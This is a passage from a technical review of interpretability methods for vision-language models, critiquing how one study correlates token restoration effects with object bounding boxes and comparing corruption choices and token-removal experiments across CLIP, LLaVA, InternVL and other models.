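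Images that the corruption barely affected have inflated Γ values, which can distort a pooled correlation even more. Suppose ten images each have 256 tokens, a 20-token target and one influential token. In nine of them, that token lies inside the target and has a Γ of 0.05. In the tenth, it lies outside and has a Γ of 0.75 because of a small gap. The average of the ten separate correlations is 0.19, but the tenth image's unreliable Γ lowers the pooled correlation to 0.03.

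Pooling also makes a result look more certain than it is, because tokens from the same image share a box, a noise pattern and a score gap, so they aren't independent. With 256 tokens per image, 100 images provide 25,600 data points for each layer. Treating these as independent would give the correlation a standard error of about 0.006, which would put 0.062 about ten standard errors above zero. *Repeated Measures Correlation* warns that ordinary correlation assumes independent errors and often produces erroneous results when applied to several measurements from the same participant. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* also describes using repeated measurements of the same sample to increase the sample size as wrong.

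Kumar S and colleagues could avoid these problems by calculating one correlation per image and reporting the spread of the 100 values. The maximum would still vary with the size of the target, so readers would also need the box sizes.

### The share of influence inside the box

A more direct measure is the share of all positive influence that belongs to tokens inside the box. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses this measure for heat maps, under the name energy-based pointing game. Applied to Γ, it is

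$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_t M_t\, \Gamma_t^{+}}{\sum_t \Gamma_t^{+}},$$

where M is 1 for tokens inside the box and 0 for the rest, and Γ⁺ is Γ with negative values set to 0. In the example with one influential token inside the target, the share is 1, although the correlation was only 0.22.

The share has to be compared with the base rate, the proportion of the image that the box covers. Suppose 30% of the positive Γ lies inside a target of 20 tokens out of 256. The target makes up only 7.8% of the image, so the average target token has about five times as much influence as the average token elsewhere. Reporting only that 70% of the influence lies outside the target would therefore be misleading. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) corrects for box size in a similar way, dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the box by the average for pixels inside it.

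*Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that a few pixels with extreme scores could dominate a sum of scores, so it instead counted how many of the n highest-scoring pixels lay inside a box of n pixels. It used only images in which the box covered less than a third of the area. If the target covers 20 of 256 tokens, an average of 1.6 of the top 20 tokens would fall inside it by chance.

Dropping negative values also makes small random errors add up. Suppose 255 tokens have no real effect, and their Γ values are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.005. The positive values would add up to about 0.5, not far below the 0.718 of the paper's most prominent example. Averaging Γ over several noise samples before dropping negative values would reduce this error.

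The target's position matters too. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that always pointing to the centre of the picture does well on a common test of whether a heat map finds the object. A central target could therefore contain many influential tokens just because CLIP relies on the centre of every image. Placing the boxes from other photographs on the same map of Γ would give a fairer base rate than area alone.

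*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) measured the share inside the box for CLIP, but used gradients instead of restoring tokens. The method moves from a black image and an empty caption to the real ones in 50 steps. At each step, it calculates how strongly the image and text vectors respond to changes in each patch and each word. Combining these responses gives a value for every patch-word pair, which separates a patch's influence on the match with "mug" from its influence on the match with the rest of the caption.

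On about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the median share inside the object's box was 72.3% for one of the original CLIP models. With the simplest method Moeller and colleagues compared, multiplying the final patch vectors by the word vectors, the share was only 18.1% on the same pairs. When they deleted patches in ranked order, the similarity score fell faster than when they deleted them in random order, so the ranking reflects how the model behaves.

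The result varied widely between versions of CLIP. Models with the same architecture had medians of 49.4% when trained on LAION and 38.5% when trained on DataComp. Knowing which version Kumar S and colleagues used would therefore help explain their result.

The two experiments are not directly comparable. Moeller and colleagues looked only at the words that name the object, while Kumar S and colleagues used CLIP's score for the whole phrase. In the COCO test, each object was also the only one of its kind in the picture, which makes it easier to match with a word. Moeller and colleagues measured the patches near the end of the encoder and caution that attention has already mixed information between them by then. Still, their results make it hard to read 0.062 as evidence that CLIP generally ignores an object's location.

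### When evidence lies outside the box

Some phrases can't be understood from the pixels inside the box. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, built a dataset by choosing photographs with two to four objects of the same type and asking people to describe one of them so that someone else could find it. One description identifies a backpack by the blue suitcase underneath it, so a model that checks the whole description has to use the suitcase as well as the backpack inside the box.

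Images in such datasets often contain several objects of the same category. *AMLRIS* (2026) reports an average of 3.9 such objects per image for RefCOCO, a widely used dataset with short phrases. If the 100 images in the CLIP experiment are similar, the photograph of the lady with the blue shirt may also show other women.

CLIP scores the whole picture against the phrase, so one of those other women is legitimate evidence for "lady", and a blue shirt on someone else is legitimate evidence for "blue shirt". Tokens on either could therefore have a high Γ although they lie outside the box. Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP often distinguishes between objects of different kinds. When a caption mentioned two objects, the words for one counted against the region of the other in 65.6% of cases. But they did not test two objects of the same kind, which is what referring phrases usually involve.

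The surroundings can also make an object more likely. Moeller and colleagues found that about half of the cases with less than 20% of the influence inside the box were scenes with objects that usually appear together, such as bathrooms and offices. But relying on the surroundings can fail in unusual settings. Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

However, some evidence outside the box is not legitimate. *Analyzing Classifiers* describes an older type of image classifier that recognised boats mainly by the water below them and horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Water is a real clue to a boat, but the tag has nothing to do with horses. Both lie outside the box, so we can't tell from a token's location whether the model is using context sensibly or relying on an accident of its training data.

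Testing CLIP on pictures with uninformative backgrounds would separate these explanations more clearly. Arras and colleagues built 10,000 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes on a plain grey surface, with 39,761 questions that each concern a single object. If restoring background tokens in such scenes still recovered much of the score, neither useful context nor a lookalike could explain it, provided the phrase fitted only one shape. With real photographs, researchers could group the phrases by the evidence they require. *RefBench-PRO* already separates phrases about an object's attributes from those about its position or its relation to other objects. A phrase about the colour of a shirt should need less evidence from elsewhere in the picture than one about who is standing next to whom. Kumar S and colleagues report a single correlation for all their phrases, without separating these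 types.

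## The same test on larger models and with other corruptions

CLIP only rates how well a picture matches a text, so results from it may not hold for models that write answers. Kumar S and colleagues repeated their test on six such models: DeepSeek-VL, Qwen-2.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5, InternVL and SmolVLM. They also replaced the Gaussian noise with two other corruptions, blur and what they call DDPM-based corruption. The second is named after denoising diffusion probabilistic models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step.

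They ran the test ten times per corruption for four of the models, six times for InternVL and once for SmolVLM. The table gives averages over those runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The top-k overlap is the average number of tokens that two top-k lists share.

| Model | Runs | Correlation, DDPM | Correlation, blur | Largest Γ, DDPM | Largest Γ, blur | Overlap, DDPM | Overlap, blur |
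|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 10 | 0.053 ± 0.033 | 0.052 ± 0.004 | 0.387 ± 0.160 | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 10 | 0.091 ± 0.042 | 0.029 ± 0.010 | 0.537 ± 0.382 | 0.803 ± 0.087 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10 | 0.042 ± 0.017 | −0.022 ± 0.005 | 0.317 ± 0.111 | 0.507 ± 0.022 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10 | 0.051 ± 0.033 | 0.046 ± 0.0001 | 0.945 ± 0.371 | 0.637 ± 0.003 | 2.02 | 1.81 |
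| InternVL | 6 | 0.040 ± 0.022 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 0.391 ± 0.217 | 0.319 ± 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SmolVLM | 1 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.173 | −0.491 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Two of the model names are ambiguous. For Qwen-2.5, Kumar S and colleagues cite the technical report on the text-only language models, but they presumably tested the vision-language version, Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA, they cite the original 2023 model, but their table lists LLaVA-1.5. They don't give the size of any of the six models.

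### Correlations across runs and corruptions

All twelve correlations are close to zero, which Kumar S and colleagues take as preliminary evidence that the CLIP result extends to other models. But the limits of comparing Γ with IoU also apply here, and they get worse as the number of tokens grows. With 576 tokens, a single influential token inside a target that covers 8% of the image gives a correlation of 0.14. LLaVA-NeXT can encode a picture as an overview plus four tiles, or 2,880 tokens, which lowers the correlation in this example to 0.06. The model's actual correlation of 0.042 under DDPM corruption would be two thirds of that value.

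The standard deviations show how much the results vary between random seeds, but they may not show how much they would vary with other photographs. The blur results make this hard to judge. Blurring isn't random, so the same pictures blurred in the same way should give the same correlation every time, yet the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.004 for DeepSeek-VL and 0.010 for Qwen. The seed must therefore have changed something else, such as the choice of pictures or the strength of the blur, but Kumar S and colleagues don't say what.

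The correlations are low under both corruptions, but they also depend on which corruption is used. Qwen's is three times as high under DDPM corruption as under blur, and LLaVA-NeXT's changes sign. If the runs are independent, LLaVA-NeXT's change of 0.064 is more than ten times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Kumar S and colleagues acknowledge that the corruption can affect the measured contributions.

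Kumar S and colleagues use the largest Γ values to argue that the models do contain influential tokens, but not in the right place. However, the largest of several hundred values will be high even if all of them are scattered around zero. If the Γ values of 576 tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1, we'd expect the largest to be about 0.31. It would help to know whether the same token has the largest value when the noise changes. LLaVA-1.5's average of 0.945 under DDPM corruption is also less reliable than it looks. The standard deviation over the ten runs is 0.371, which is possible only if at least one run exceeded 1. That may mean the gap between the clean and corrupted scores was small.

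### Overlap between the top-ranked tokens

Kumar S and colleagues don't state how many tokens each top-k list contains, but we can infer it from another column of their table, the Jaccard index. This is the number of tokens that two lists share divided by the number of different tokens in both lists together. If two lists of k tokens share m tokens, the index is

$$J = \frac{m}{2k - m}.$$

The lists probably contain ten tokens each (k = 10). Two lists of that length that share one token have a Jaccard index of 1/19. SmolVLM's average overlap under blur is 0.0289, so if its lists never shared more than one token, the average Jaccard index would be 0.0289/19, or 0.0015, which matches the table. Lists of 9 or 11 tokens would give 0.0017 or 0.0014.

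Kumar S and colleagues don't define the two lists, but they are presumably the tokens with the highest Γ and those with the highest IoU. Two random lists of ten from 576 tokens share an average of 10 × 10/576, or about 0.17 tokens. LLaVA-1.5's overlap of 2.02 under DDPM corruption is nearly 12 times as high, and DeepSeek-VL's 1.17 is nearly 7 times as high. If the lists are what they seem to be, the most influential tokens in both models lie on the target far more often than they would by chance, which is a different conclusion from the one the correlation suggests.

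Even an overlap of 2 may understate how many of the ten most influential tokens lie inside the target's box. Every patch wholly inside the box has the same IoU, so for a target with 46 such patches, the software has to choose its ten some other way, perhaps by their order in the sequence. If the ten most influential tokens were scattered at random among those 46, an average of 10 × 10/46, or about 2.2, would be among the ten the software picked. LLaVA-1.5's result is therefore close to what we'd expect if all ten lay inside a target of this size. It doesn't prove that they did, because targets vary in size. For a target of exactly ten patches, an overlap of 2 would mean that eight of the ten most influential tokens lay elsewhere. Counting how many of them lie anywhere inside the box would distinguish these cases.

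The overlaps also differ with how the models encode images. DeepSeek-VL, Qwen and LLaVA-1.5 represent the picture as a single grid, and their overlaps range from 0.57 to 2.02. LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL and SmolVLM (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, *SmolVLM*, 2025) cut large pictures into tiles, and their overlaps range from 0.02 to 0.21. Part of the difference arises because tiling adds tokens, which lowers the overlap we'd expect by chance. But the difference could also come from an error in matching tokens to places. Each tile has its own grid, and Kumar S and colleagues don't explain how they mapped those grids back onto the picture. If they treated the tokens of several tiles as one large grid, most tokens would end up in the wrong place, and both the overlap and the correlation would fall towards chance levels regardless of how the model works.

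### SmolVLM's negative values

The original table contains two implausible numbers for SmolVLM. The first is a Jaccard index of −0.0011 under DDPM corruption. The index is a ratio of counts, so it can't be negative. SmolVLM's overlap in that test was 0.0215, and dividing this by 19 gives 0.0011, so the minus sign is probably a typo.

The other is the largest Γ under blur, −0.491. If this were the maximum, restoring any token would have moved the score further from its clean value. With so many tokens, we'd expect at least a few to have almost no effect, which would put the maximum near zero or above it. Kumar S and colleagues may have ranked the tokens by the absolute value of Γ, or they may have picked the token that raised the score most, whose Γ would be negative whenever the blurred picture scored higher than the clean one. They note that a single run isn't enough for conclusions about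 SmolVLM's stability, and these values are a further reason to set its results aside.

### The output score

Γ depends on an output score, but we don't know which score Kumar S and colleagues used for the six larger models. They define the score as the similarity between an image vector and a text vector, then report applying the same procedure to all the models. But LLaVA-1.5 produces a probability for each possible next token and has no separate text vector to compare with the image.

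They could have used the probability of a correct answer, or the probability that the model would produce the referring phrase as a caption. These scores depend on different evidence, since a caption can reflect the entire scene. They could also have compared the vision encoder's output with that of the text encoder it was originally trained with. In that case the score did not involve the language model, and the LLaVA-1.5 result is little more than a second test of CLIP.

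Other studies define their scores more clearly. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces four model families, including LLaVA and InternVL3. It adds enough noise to all visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, and measures the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect word at the last input position. Researchers can calculate this difference for any model that generates text if they choose the two words in advance.

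The choice of metric can determine whether evidence against the right answer shows up. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda used a corruption that left GPT-2 small giving the right word an average probability of 0.03. Because probabilities can't fall below zero, a component that worked against the right word could lower its probability by at most 0.03 on average. Using probability, they missed one of two components known to hurt performance, but they found both using the difference between logits. In an image, tokens on a blue mug that count against the answer "red" could go unnoticed for the same reason.

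### Models with SigLIP encoders

Kumar S and colleagues say their experiments mainly cover models with Vision Transformer encoders, and they leave models with SigLIP encoders to future work. But SigLIP encoders are also Vision Transformers, and differ from CLIP's in how they are trained. CLIP is trained to pick the matching text from all the texts in a batch, whereas SigLIP is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as matching or not.

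Two of the six models, SmolVLM and DeepSeek-VL, already use SigLIP. Marafioti and colleagues use SigLIP encoders in all three sizes of SmolVLM, and *DeepSeek-VL* (2024) describes an encoder that combines SigLIP with SAM, a model trained to outline objects. SmolVLM's results are unreliable, but DeepSeek-VL had ten runs per corruption, and its correlations of 0.053 and 0.052 are close to those of LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's encoder. This is weak evidence that the choice between CLIP and SigLIP has little effect on the correlation.

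The evidence from DeepSeek-VL is weak partly because the model processes each picture twice. SigLIP receives a 384-by-384-pixel version and produces 576 vectors. SAM receives a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel version, and further layers reduce its output to another 576 vectors. The model joins the two sets, so each of its 576 visual tokens comes half from SigLIP and half from SAM. Restoring a token inside SigLIP leaves the SAM half corrupted. Kumar S and colleagues don't say whether they restored vectors in SigLIP, in SAM or after the two were joined. A low Γ could therefore mean that the token was unimportant or that its other half was still corrupted.

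### Does size matter?

The six models differ in their encoders, training data, image resolution, connectors and language models, so we couldn't attribute a difference in their correlations to size even if we knew how big each model was. "Larger" doesn't always fit either, since the smallest SmolVLM has only 256 million parameters. Kumar S and colleagues ask whether more capable models rely more on the target, and plan to compare several generations of models. Those results would be just as hard to interpret, because a newer generation usually differs from the last in many ways.

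A better test would compare models from one family, such as the SmolVLM versions with 256 and 500 million parameters. Both use the same type of encoder, with 93 million parameters, but their language models have 135 and 360 million. The version with 2.2 billion parameters has a larger encoder and a larger language model, so including it would not isolate the effect of either. In LLaVA-1.5, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues used for removal experiments, the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters share a frozen encoder.

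Researchers would also have to keep the number of tokens constant. SmolVLM's small encoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 1,024 tokens, which the model merges in square blocks. Blocks of 4 by 4 reduce them to 64 tokens, each covering 64 by 64 pixels, while blocks of 2 by 2 leave 256. Marafioti and colleagues found that the best block size depended on the size of the model, but a change in block size could shift the correlation by itself.

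The test should use the same pictures and questions for every model, limited to those that all the models answer correctly. The strength of the corruption should vary by model so that each model's score falls by a similar amount, since the same blur may lower a larger model's score less. Two sizes wouldn't be enough to establish a trend, because two models can differ for reasons unrelated to size.

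Outside researchers could not run these tests on closed models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Kumar S and colleagues tested only through its answers. Restoring a token requires reading and overwriting vectors inside the model, which Google's public interface does not allow. Outsiders can cover part of a picture and check whether the answer changes, but this shows only whether the region matters, not which tokens hold its information or at which layer. Google could run the full test itself, but everyone else has to infer how closed frontier models use visual tokens by analogy with open ones.

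### What each corruption removes

Restoring a token can recover only information that the corruption removed. If the corruption leaves a token's vector unchanged, restoring the clean vector changes nothing, and Γ is 0. The choice of corruption therefore determines which tokens can appear influential. The table lists common corruptions.

| Corruption | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
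| Gaussian noise | Fine detail, and nearly everything if the noise is strong | Large shapes and colours if the noise is weak |
| Blur | Edges, texture and lettering | Rough colours and layout |
| Diffusion without regeneration | Detail and contrast, under growing noise | A faded, noisy version of the picture |
| Diffusion with regeneration | Details that the model has to reinvent | A natural-looking picture, often with a similar layout |
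| Uniform grey image | All content | Only the tokens' positions |
| Average embedding | Whatever sets the chosen tokens apart from an average one | All other tokens |
| Inpainting | One object, which plausible background replaces | The rest of the picture |
| Semantic edit | One property, such as the mug's colour | The rest of the picture and the object's other properties |

The table has two entries for diffusion because "DDPM-based corruption" could refer to either. A diffusion model first learns from pictures with added noise. At step t of this process, the picture is

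$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where x₀ is the original, ε is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. When ᾱ is 0.25, the original keeps half its contrast and the noise has a weight of 0.87. An experimenter could stop there, which would be much like the Gaussian noise in the CLIP test. Alternatively, the diffusion model could remove the noise again and produce a clean picture with different details, perhaps with a bowl in place of the mug. Kumar S and colleagues don't say which they did, or how much noise they used.

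Unlike noise, blur preserves a lot of information. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) uses a strong blur with a radius of 30 pixels, which it describes as removing fine detail while keeping the overall structure of the image. For the question "What colour is the mug?", the blurred picture still contains a reddish patch in the right place, so the score may hardly fall, which would make Γ unstable. If the question is about lettering on the mug, the same blur removes the evidence completely.

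Blur also spreads evidence of the target beyond its boundary. Suppose the mug is a square 84 pixels wide, or 6 by 6 patches, and the blur has a standard deviation of 30 pixels. The colour at the centre of the mug becomes about 70% mug and 30% background, and the colour of the wall 14 pixels from the middle of the mug's edge becomes about 27% mug. Restoring the wall token there removes some of the red from the corrupted picture. This could lower the score for "a red mug" and give the token a negative Γ, even if the model does not use that piece of wall in the clean photograph.

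Uniform images avoid this problem but remove the whole scene. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares noise, black images and white images in Qwen3-VL-4B. It restores the states at the text positions in all layers and measures how often the right answer returns. For questions about relations between objects, the rates were 94.9% with noise, 95.1% with black images and 94.7% with white images. For recognition, the rate was 81.9% with noise and 91.7% with either uniform image. Because the test restored only text positions, it doesn't show whether the three corruptions would identify the same visual tokens as important.

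### Noise and word replacement in language models

Experiments with text show more directly that the choice of corruption can change where an effect appears to be. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds Gaussian noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, as Meng and colleagues did. The other replaces the name with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", which gives the model an ordinary sentence with a different answer.

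They used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had located factual recall. They restored the MLP output at the last token of the landmark's name, in several adjacent layers at a time. The MLP is the step in each layer that processes every token separately. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together.

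A second experiment suggests why. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on clean prompts they gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked in the same way but copied "John". When they added noise to that token instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. The noise removed the information about who was giving the book, but it also disrupted the mechanism that uses it.

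Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of an earlier group of heads that control which name the copying heads avoid. After a replacement, this recovered the full difference between the logits of the two names (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery). After noise, it recovered only 0.49. The heads looked about half as important under noise because other parts of the network were still receiving abnormal inputs.

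Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, but they don't dismiss all results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, another language model, replacement produced sharper peaks than noise. Noise doesn't always exaggerate an effect, so we can't correct earlier results by applying a fixed reduction. Their experiments used language models with up to 6 billion parameters and didn't include images.

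### Replacing the photograph

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, extended replacement to images by swapping a photograph for another that differed in one labelled element, rather than damaging the original. They paired, for example, a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass, and a happy face with an angry one. They then asked the model to choose between the two options and restored its internal states from the clean run.

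In tests on BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, restoring MLP outputs had large effects in the middle layers when the corruption used photo pairs. When it used Gaussian noise, only the last layers stood out. Palit and colleagues also used noise in their earlier BLIP experiment and found large effects in the last layer of the question encoder, so their result may depend partly on the corruption they chose.

Golovanevsky and colleagues consider noise unreliable, in part because several studies of other transformers found the middle layers important, as the tests with photo pairs did. This agreement makes the photo pairs more credible, but it isn't an independent check, since BLIP could differ from those transformers. They got better evidence by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to change one element of a photograph through inpainting, such as turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. The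 results closely resembled those from photo pairs and not those from noise.

They also used the photo pairs to look for attention heads that mattered across tasks, selecting those whose effect was at least two standard deviations above the average. One such head in BLIP links a word to the image patches that show the object, and another turns attention away from those patches. In LLaVA-1.5, the heads that mattered for both image and text corruption mainly reduced attention to a few dominant patches. Both models therefore contain influential heads that do something other than find the object and read its patches, although this evidence concerns heads and not individual visual tokens.

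Photo pairs have an important drawback for finding where influence lies. The puppy and the goat come from separate photographs, so the grass differs too, and every visual token changes. A high Γ for a token on the grass would therefore be as ambiguous as it is with noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues accept background differences because they expect the encoder to tolerate them, which is reasonable for comparing layers but doesn't help with comparing places in the image.

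### Editing one object

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, changed only the relevant part of the picture. For a question such as "Is the mug red?", GPT-4o proposes an alternative, such as green. SAM outlines the mug, and PowerPaint, an image editor that follows written instructions, repaints the area inside the outline. The researchers inspected the edits and discarded about 10% because they had failed or had altered something else. They sampled 12,647 questions from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, concentrating on two-answer questions about objects, attributes and relations.

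They then restored visual or question tokens at different layers of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP and measured the change in the logit of the right answer. In both models, visual tokens mattered most in the first few layers. Image and question information combined in layers 6 to 15, and question tokens mattered most after that. Information about objects became important earlier than information about attributes or relations. Tracing with a corruption that removes mainly attributes could therefore identify later layers than tracing with one that removes whole objects, even in the same model.

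Wang and colleagues also looked for helpful and harmful attention heads by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. Helpful heads mostly attended to the relevant object, while harmful ones often attended to distracting parts of the background. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.7% to 89.5%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. The gain may be overstated because they selected and tested the heads on the same sample. On the most common objects in POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.6%.

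These results suggest that attention to the background can be harmful, whereas Kumar S and colleagues found that some tokens outside the target raise the score. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a whole head, which can attend to both useful and misleading tokens.

They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly for the original photograph and incorrectly after the edit. This guarantees that the corruption changed the answer, and *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* applies the same rule to degraded photos. With a local edit, however, the rule also favours questions for which the model relies on the edited region. If a model recognised the mug from the saucer and the kettle, repainting the mug as a bowl might not change its answer, and the question would be dropped. We therefore can't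 use the remaining questions to estimate how often models rely on evidence outside the target, but the proportion of edits that failed to change the answer would help.

Local edits could still help explain influential tokens on the background. If only the mug's pixels change, every patch outside the edited area has the same vector in both runs before the first layer, so restoring it there must give a Γ of 0. If restoring a token on the wall at layer 15 then recovers much of the score, the token's influence must come from information about the mug that attention moved there. With noise over the whole picture, the same Γ could also come from the wall itself. Wang and colleagues used their edits to compare layers and heads, while Kumar S and colleagues compared tokens by location but corrupted the whole picture. Combining the two designs would show how much of the influence outside the target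 comes from the surroundings and how much from the object.

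## Removing all the tokens of the target

Testing tokens one at a time can miss evidence that a model draws from several tokens together. Three studies of models that write answers avoided this by removing all the target's tokens at once. In each study, the researchers ran a clean photograph through the vision encoder and connector as usual. Just before the tokens entered the language model, they replaced those on the target with the mean embedding of the visual tokens from ImageNet's validation photographs.

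Neo and colleagues, whose experiment the later two studies follow, used an average as the replacement to keep its norm, or length, close to that of real visual tokens, which are usually much longer than word vectors. Averaging achieves this only partly, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, making their mean shorter than a typical vector.

### Can the model still name the object?

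Neo and colleagues used COCO photographs with few annotated objects, in which the target was small and the only one of its kind. In three tests, they asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image, to say whether the object was in it, and to answer specific questions, such as "What is on the bed?", about 100 hand-picked photographs. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the removal. The token counts are averages for the first two tests.

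| Tokens removed | Number of tokens | Descriptions | Yes-or-no answers | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register-like tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The object's tokens clearly matter more than random ones, but two thirds of the descriptions were still correct when only those tokens were removed. The drop of over 70% reported in the paper's abstract came from removing the adjacent tokens as well. The high-gradient tokens were chosen using integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly a score responds to each token along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. Removing 40 of them did less damage than removing the object's tokens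 and their neighbours, 33.4 tokens in all.

The results for the first two tests probably come from a very small sample. Neo and colleagues report a dataset of 4,318 images, but all of LLaVA-1.5's percentages for these tests, except those for random removal, are multiples of 1/39. The figures of 33%, 72% and 5% for descriptions would be 13, 28 and 2 images out of 39. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 21% to 49% for the object alone and about 56% to 83% for the object with its neighbours.

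The same pattern appears in a larger sample, however. Neo and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Phi, which has a different language model, and its yes-or-no results are consistent with a sample of 488 images. Removing the object's tokens changed 28% of the yes-or-no answers, removing the adjacent tokens as well changed 86%, and removing 40 random tokens changed none.

*GeoLLaVA-8K* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on satellite images with LLaVA-1.5 and found a weaker effect. Removing an average of 26.5 object tokens undid 34.9% of the descriptions, compared with 14.5% for 30 random tokens. Also removing the adjacent tokens, for a total of about 50, raised the figure only to 44.8%. The evidence in these images seems to be less concentrated on the object, or removing any tokens may disturb the model more easily.

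### Drawing a box around the object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested InternVL3.5 8B and two versions of LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs with a wider range of object sizes. In one task, the model listed all the objects in the picture, choosing from COCO's categories. In the other, it gave the coordinates of a box around a named object. They scored the box by its IoU with the correct one, averaging the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each task.

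| Tokens removed | 7B: box | 7B: name | 13B: box | 13B: name | InternVL: box | InternVL: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 47.0 | 65.3 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object's interior | 31.7 | 55.3 | 43.7 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| Whole object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 0.7 | 11.3 | 0.6 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Highest gradients, 8% of the image | 15.8 | 44.0 | 13.1 | 49.2 | 30.1 | 74.7 |
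| Random, 8% of the image | 35.1 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 63.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Random, 48% of the image | 25.7 | 54.8 | 34.4 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 81.7 |
| Register-like tokens | 35.1 | 59.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 83.4 |

In LLaVA-1.5, the object took up about 8% of the tokens. Removing the object's tokens lowered the 7B model's score on the box task by 29.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 0.2. The pattern was the same for the other two models and in a second set of photographs, from Pascal VOC.

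Removing the object's tokens left all three models with about 16% of their original accuracy in the box task. In naming, the 13B LLaVA model kept 48% of its original accuracy and the 7B model kept 33%. On Pascal VOC, they kept 66% and 43%. Both versions use the same frozen encoder, so the difference arises in the connector or the language model. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues also removed the adjacent tokens in the COCO photographs, the 13B model kept 23% and the 7B model 19%. The larger model may therefore be better at using what the neighbouring tokens contain, although two models are too few to show a trend with size.

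### Register-like tokens

Another possibility was that LLaVA-1.5 recognises objects mainly from its register-like tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large norms. Neo et al. and Schaumlöffel et al. both selected tokens whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the average, which in LLaVA-1.5 was about 1% of the tokens or less.

Removing all the target's tokens had little effect on accuracy for the COCO photographs. In the study by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, box accuracy changed by at most half a point in any model, and the 7B model's naming accuracy rose by 1.4 points. The 5% figure in the test by Neo and colleagues agrees with this, but if it comes from 39 images, it is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%.

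The satellite images are an exception. Wang and colleagues undid 18.1% of the descriptions by removing an average of only 3.6 register-like tokens. Removing five random tokens undid 6.7%, and it took about 50 random tokens to match the effect of the register-like ones. The researchers don't report how often the register-like tokens lay on the object, so we can't tell whether their large effect came from the background or from the object.

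The COCO results make it unlikely that these models depend on register-like tokens to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. But removing these tokens could have little effect even if they contain information about the object and the models sometimes use them, because other tokens may hold the same information.

### How much of the object a model needs

Removing only an object's interior had little effect, which suggests that the object's tokens are partly redundant. Schaumlöffel and colleagues shrank the mask by one token on every side, so the outer tokens stayed intact. In LLaVA-1.5, this removed about 3% of the image's tokens instead of 8%. Naming accuracy fell by 2.8 points in the 7B model and rose slightly in the 13B model.

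This test is less informative than it looks because more than half of the object's tokens remained. An object only two tokens wide has no interior under this definition, so the intervention removes nothing from objects that small. The study also has no test that removes only the outer tokens, so we can't tell whether the edge is especially important or whether any large enough part of the object would suffice.

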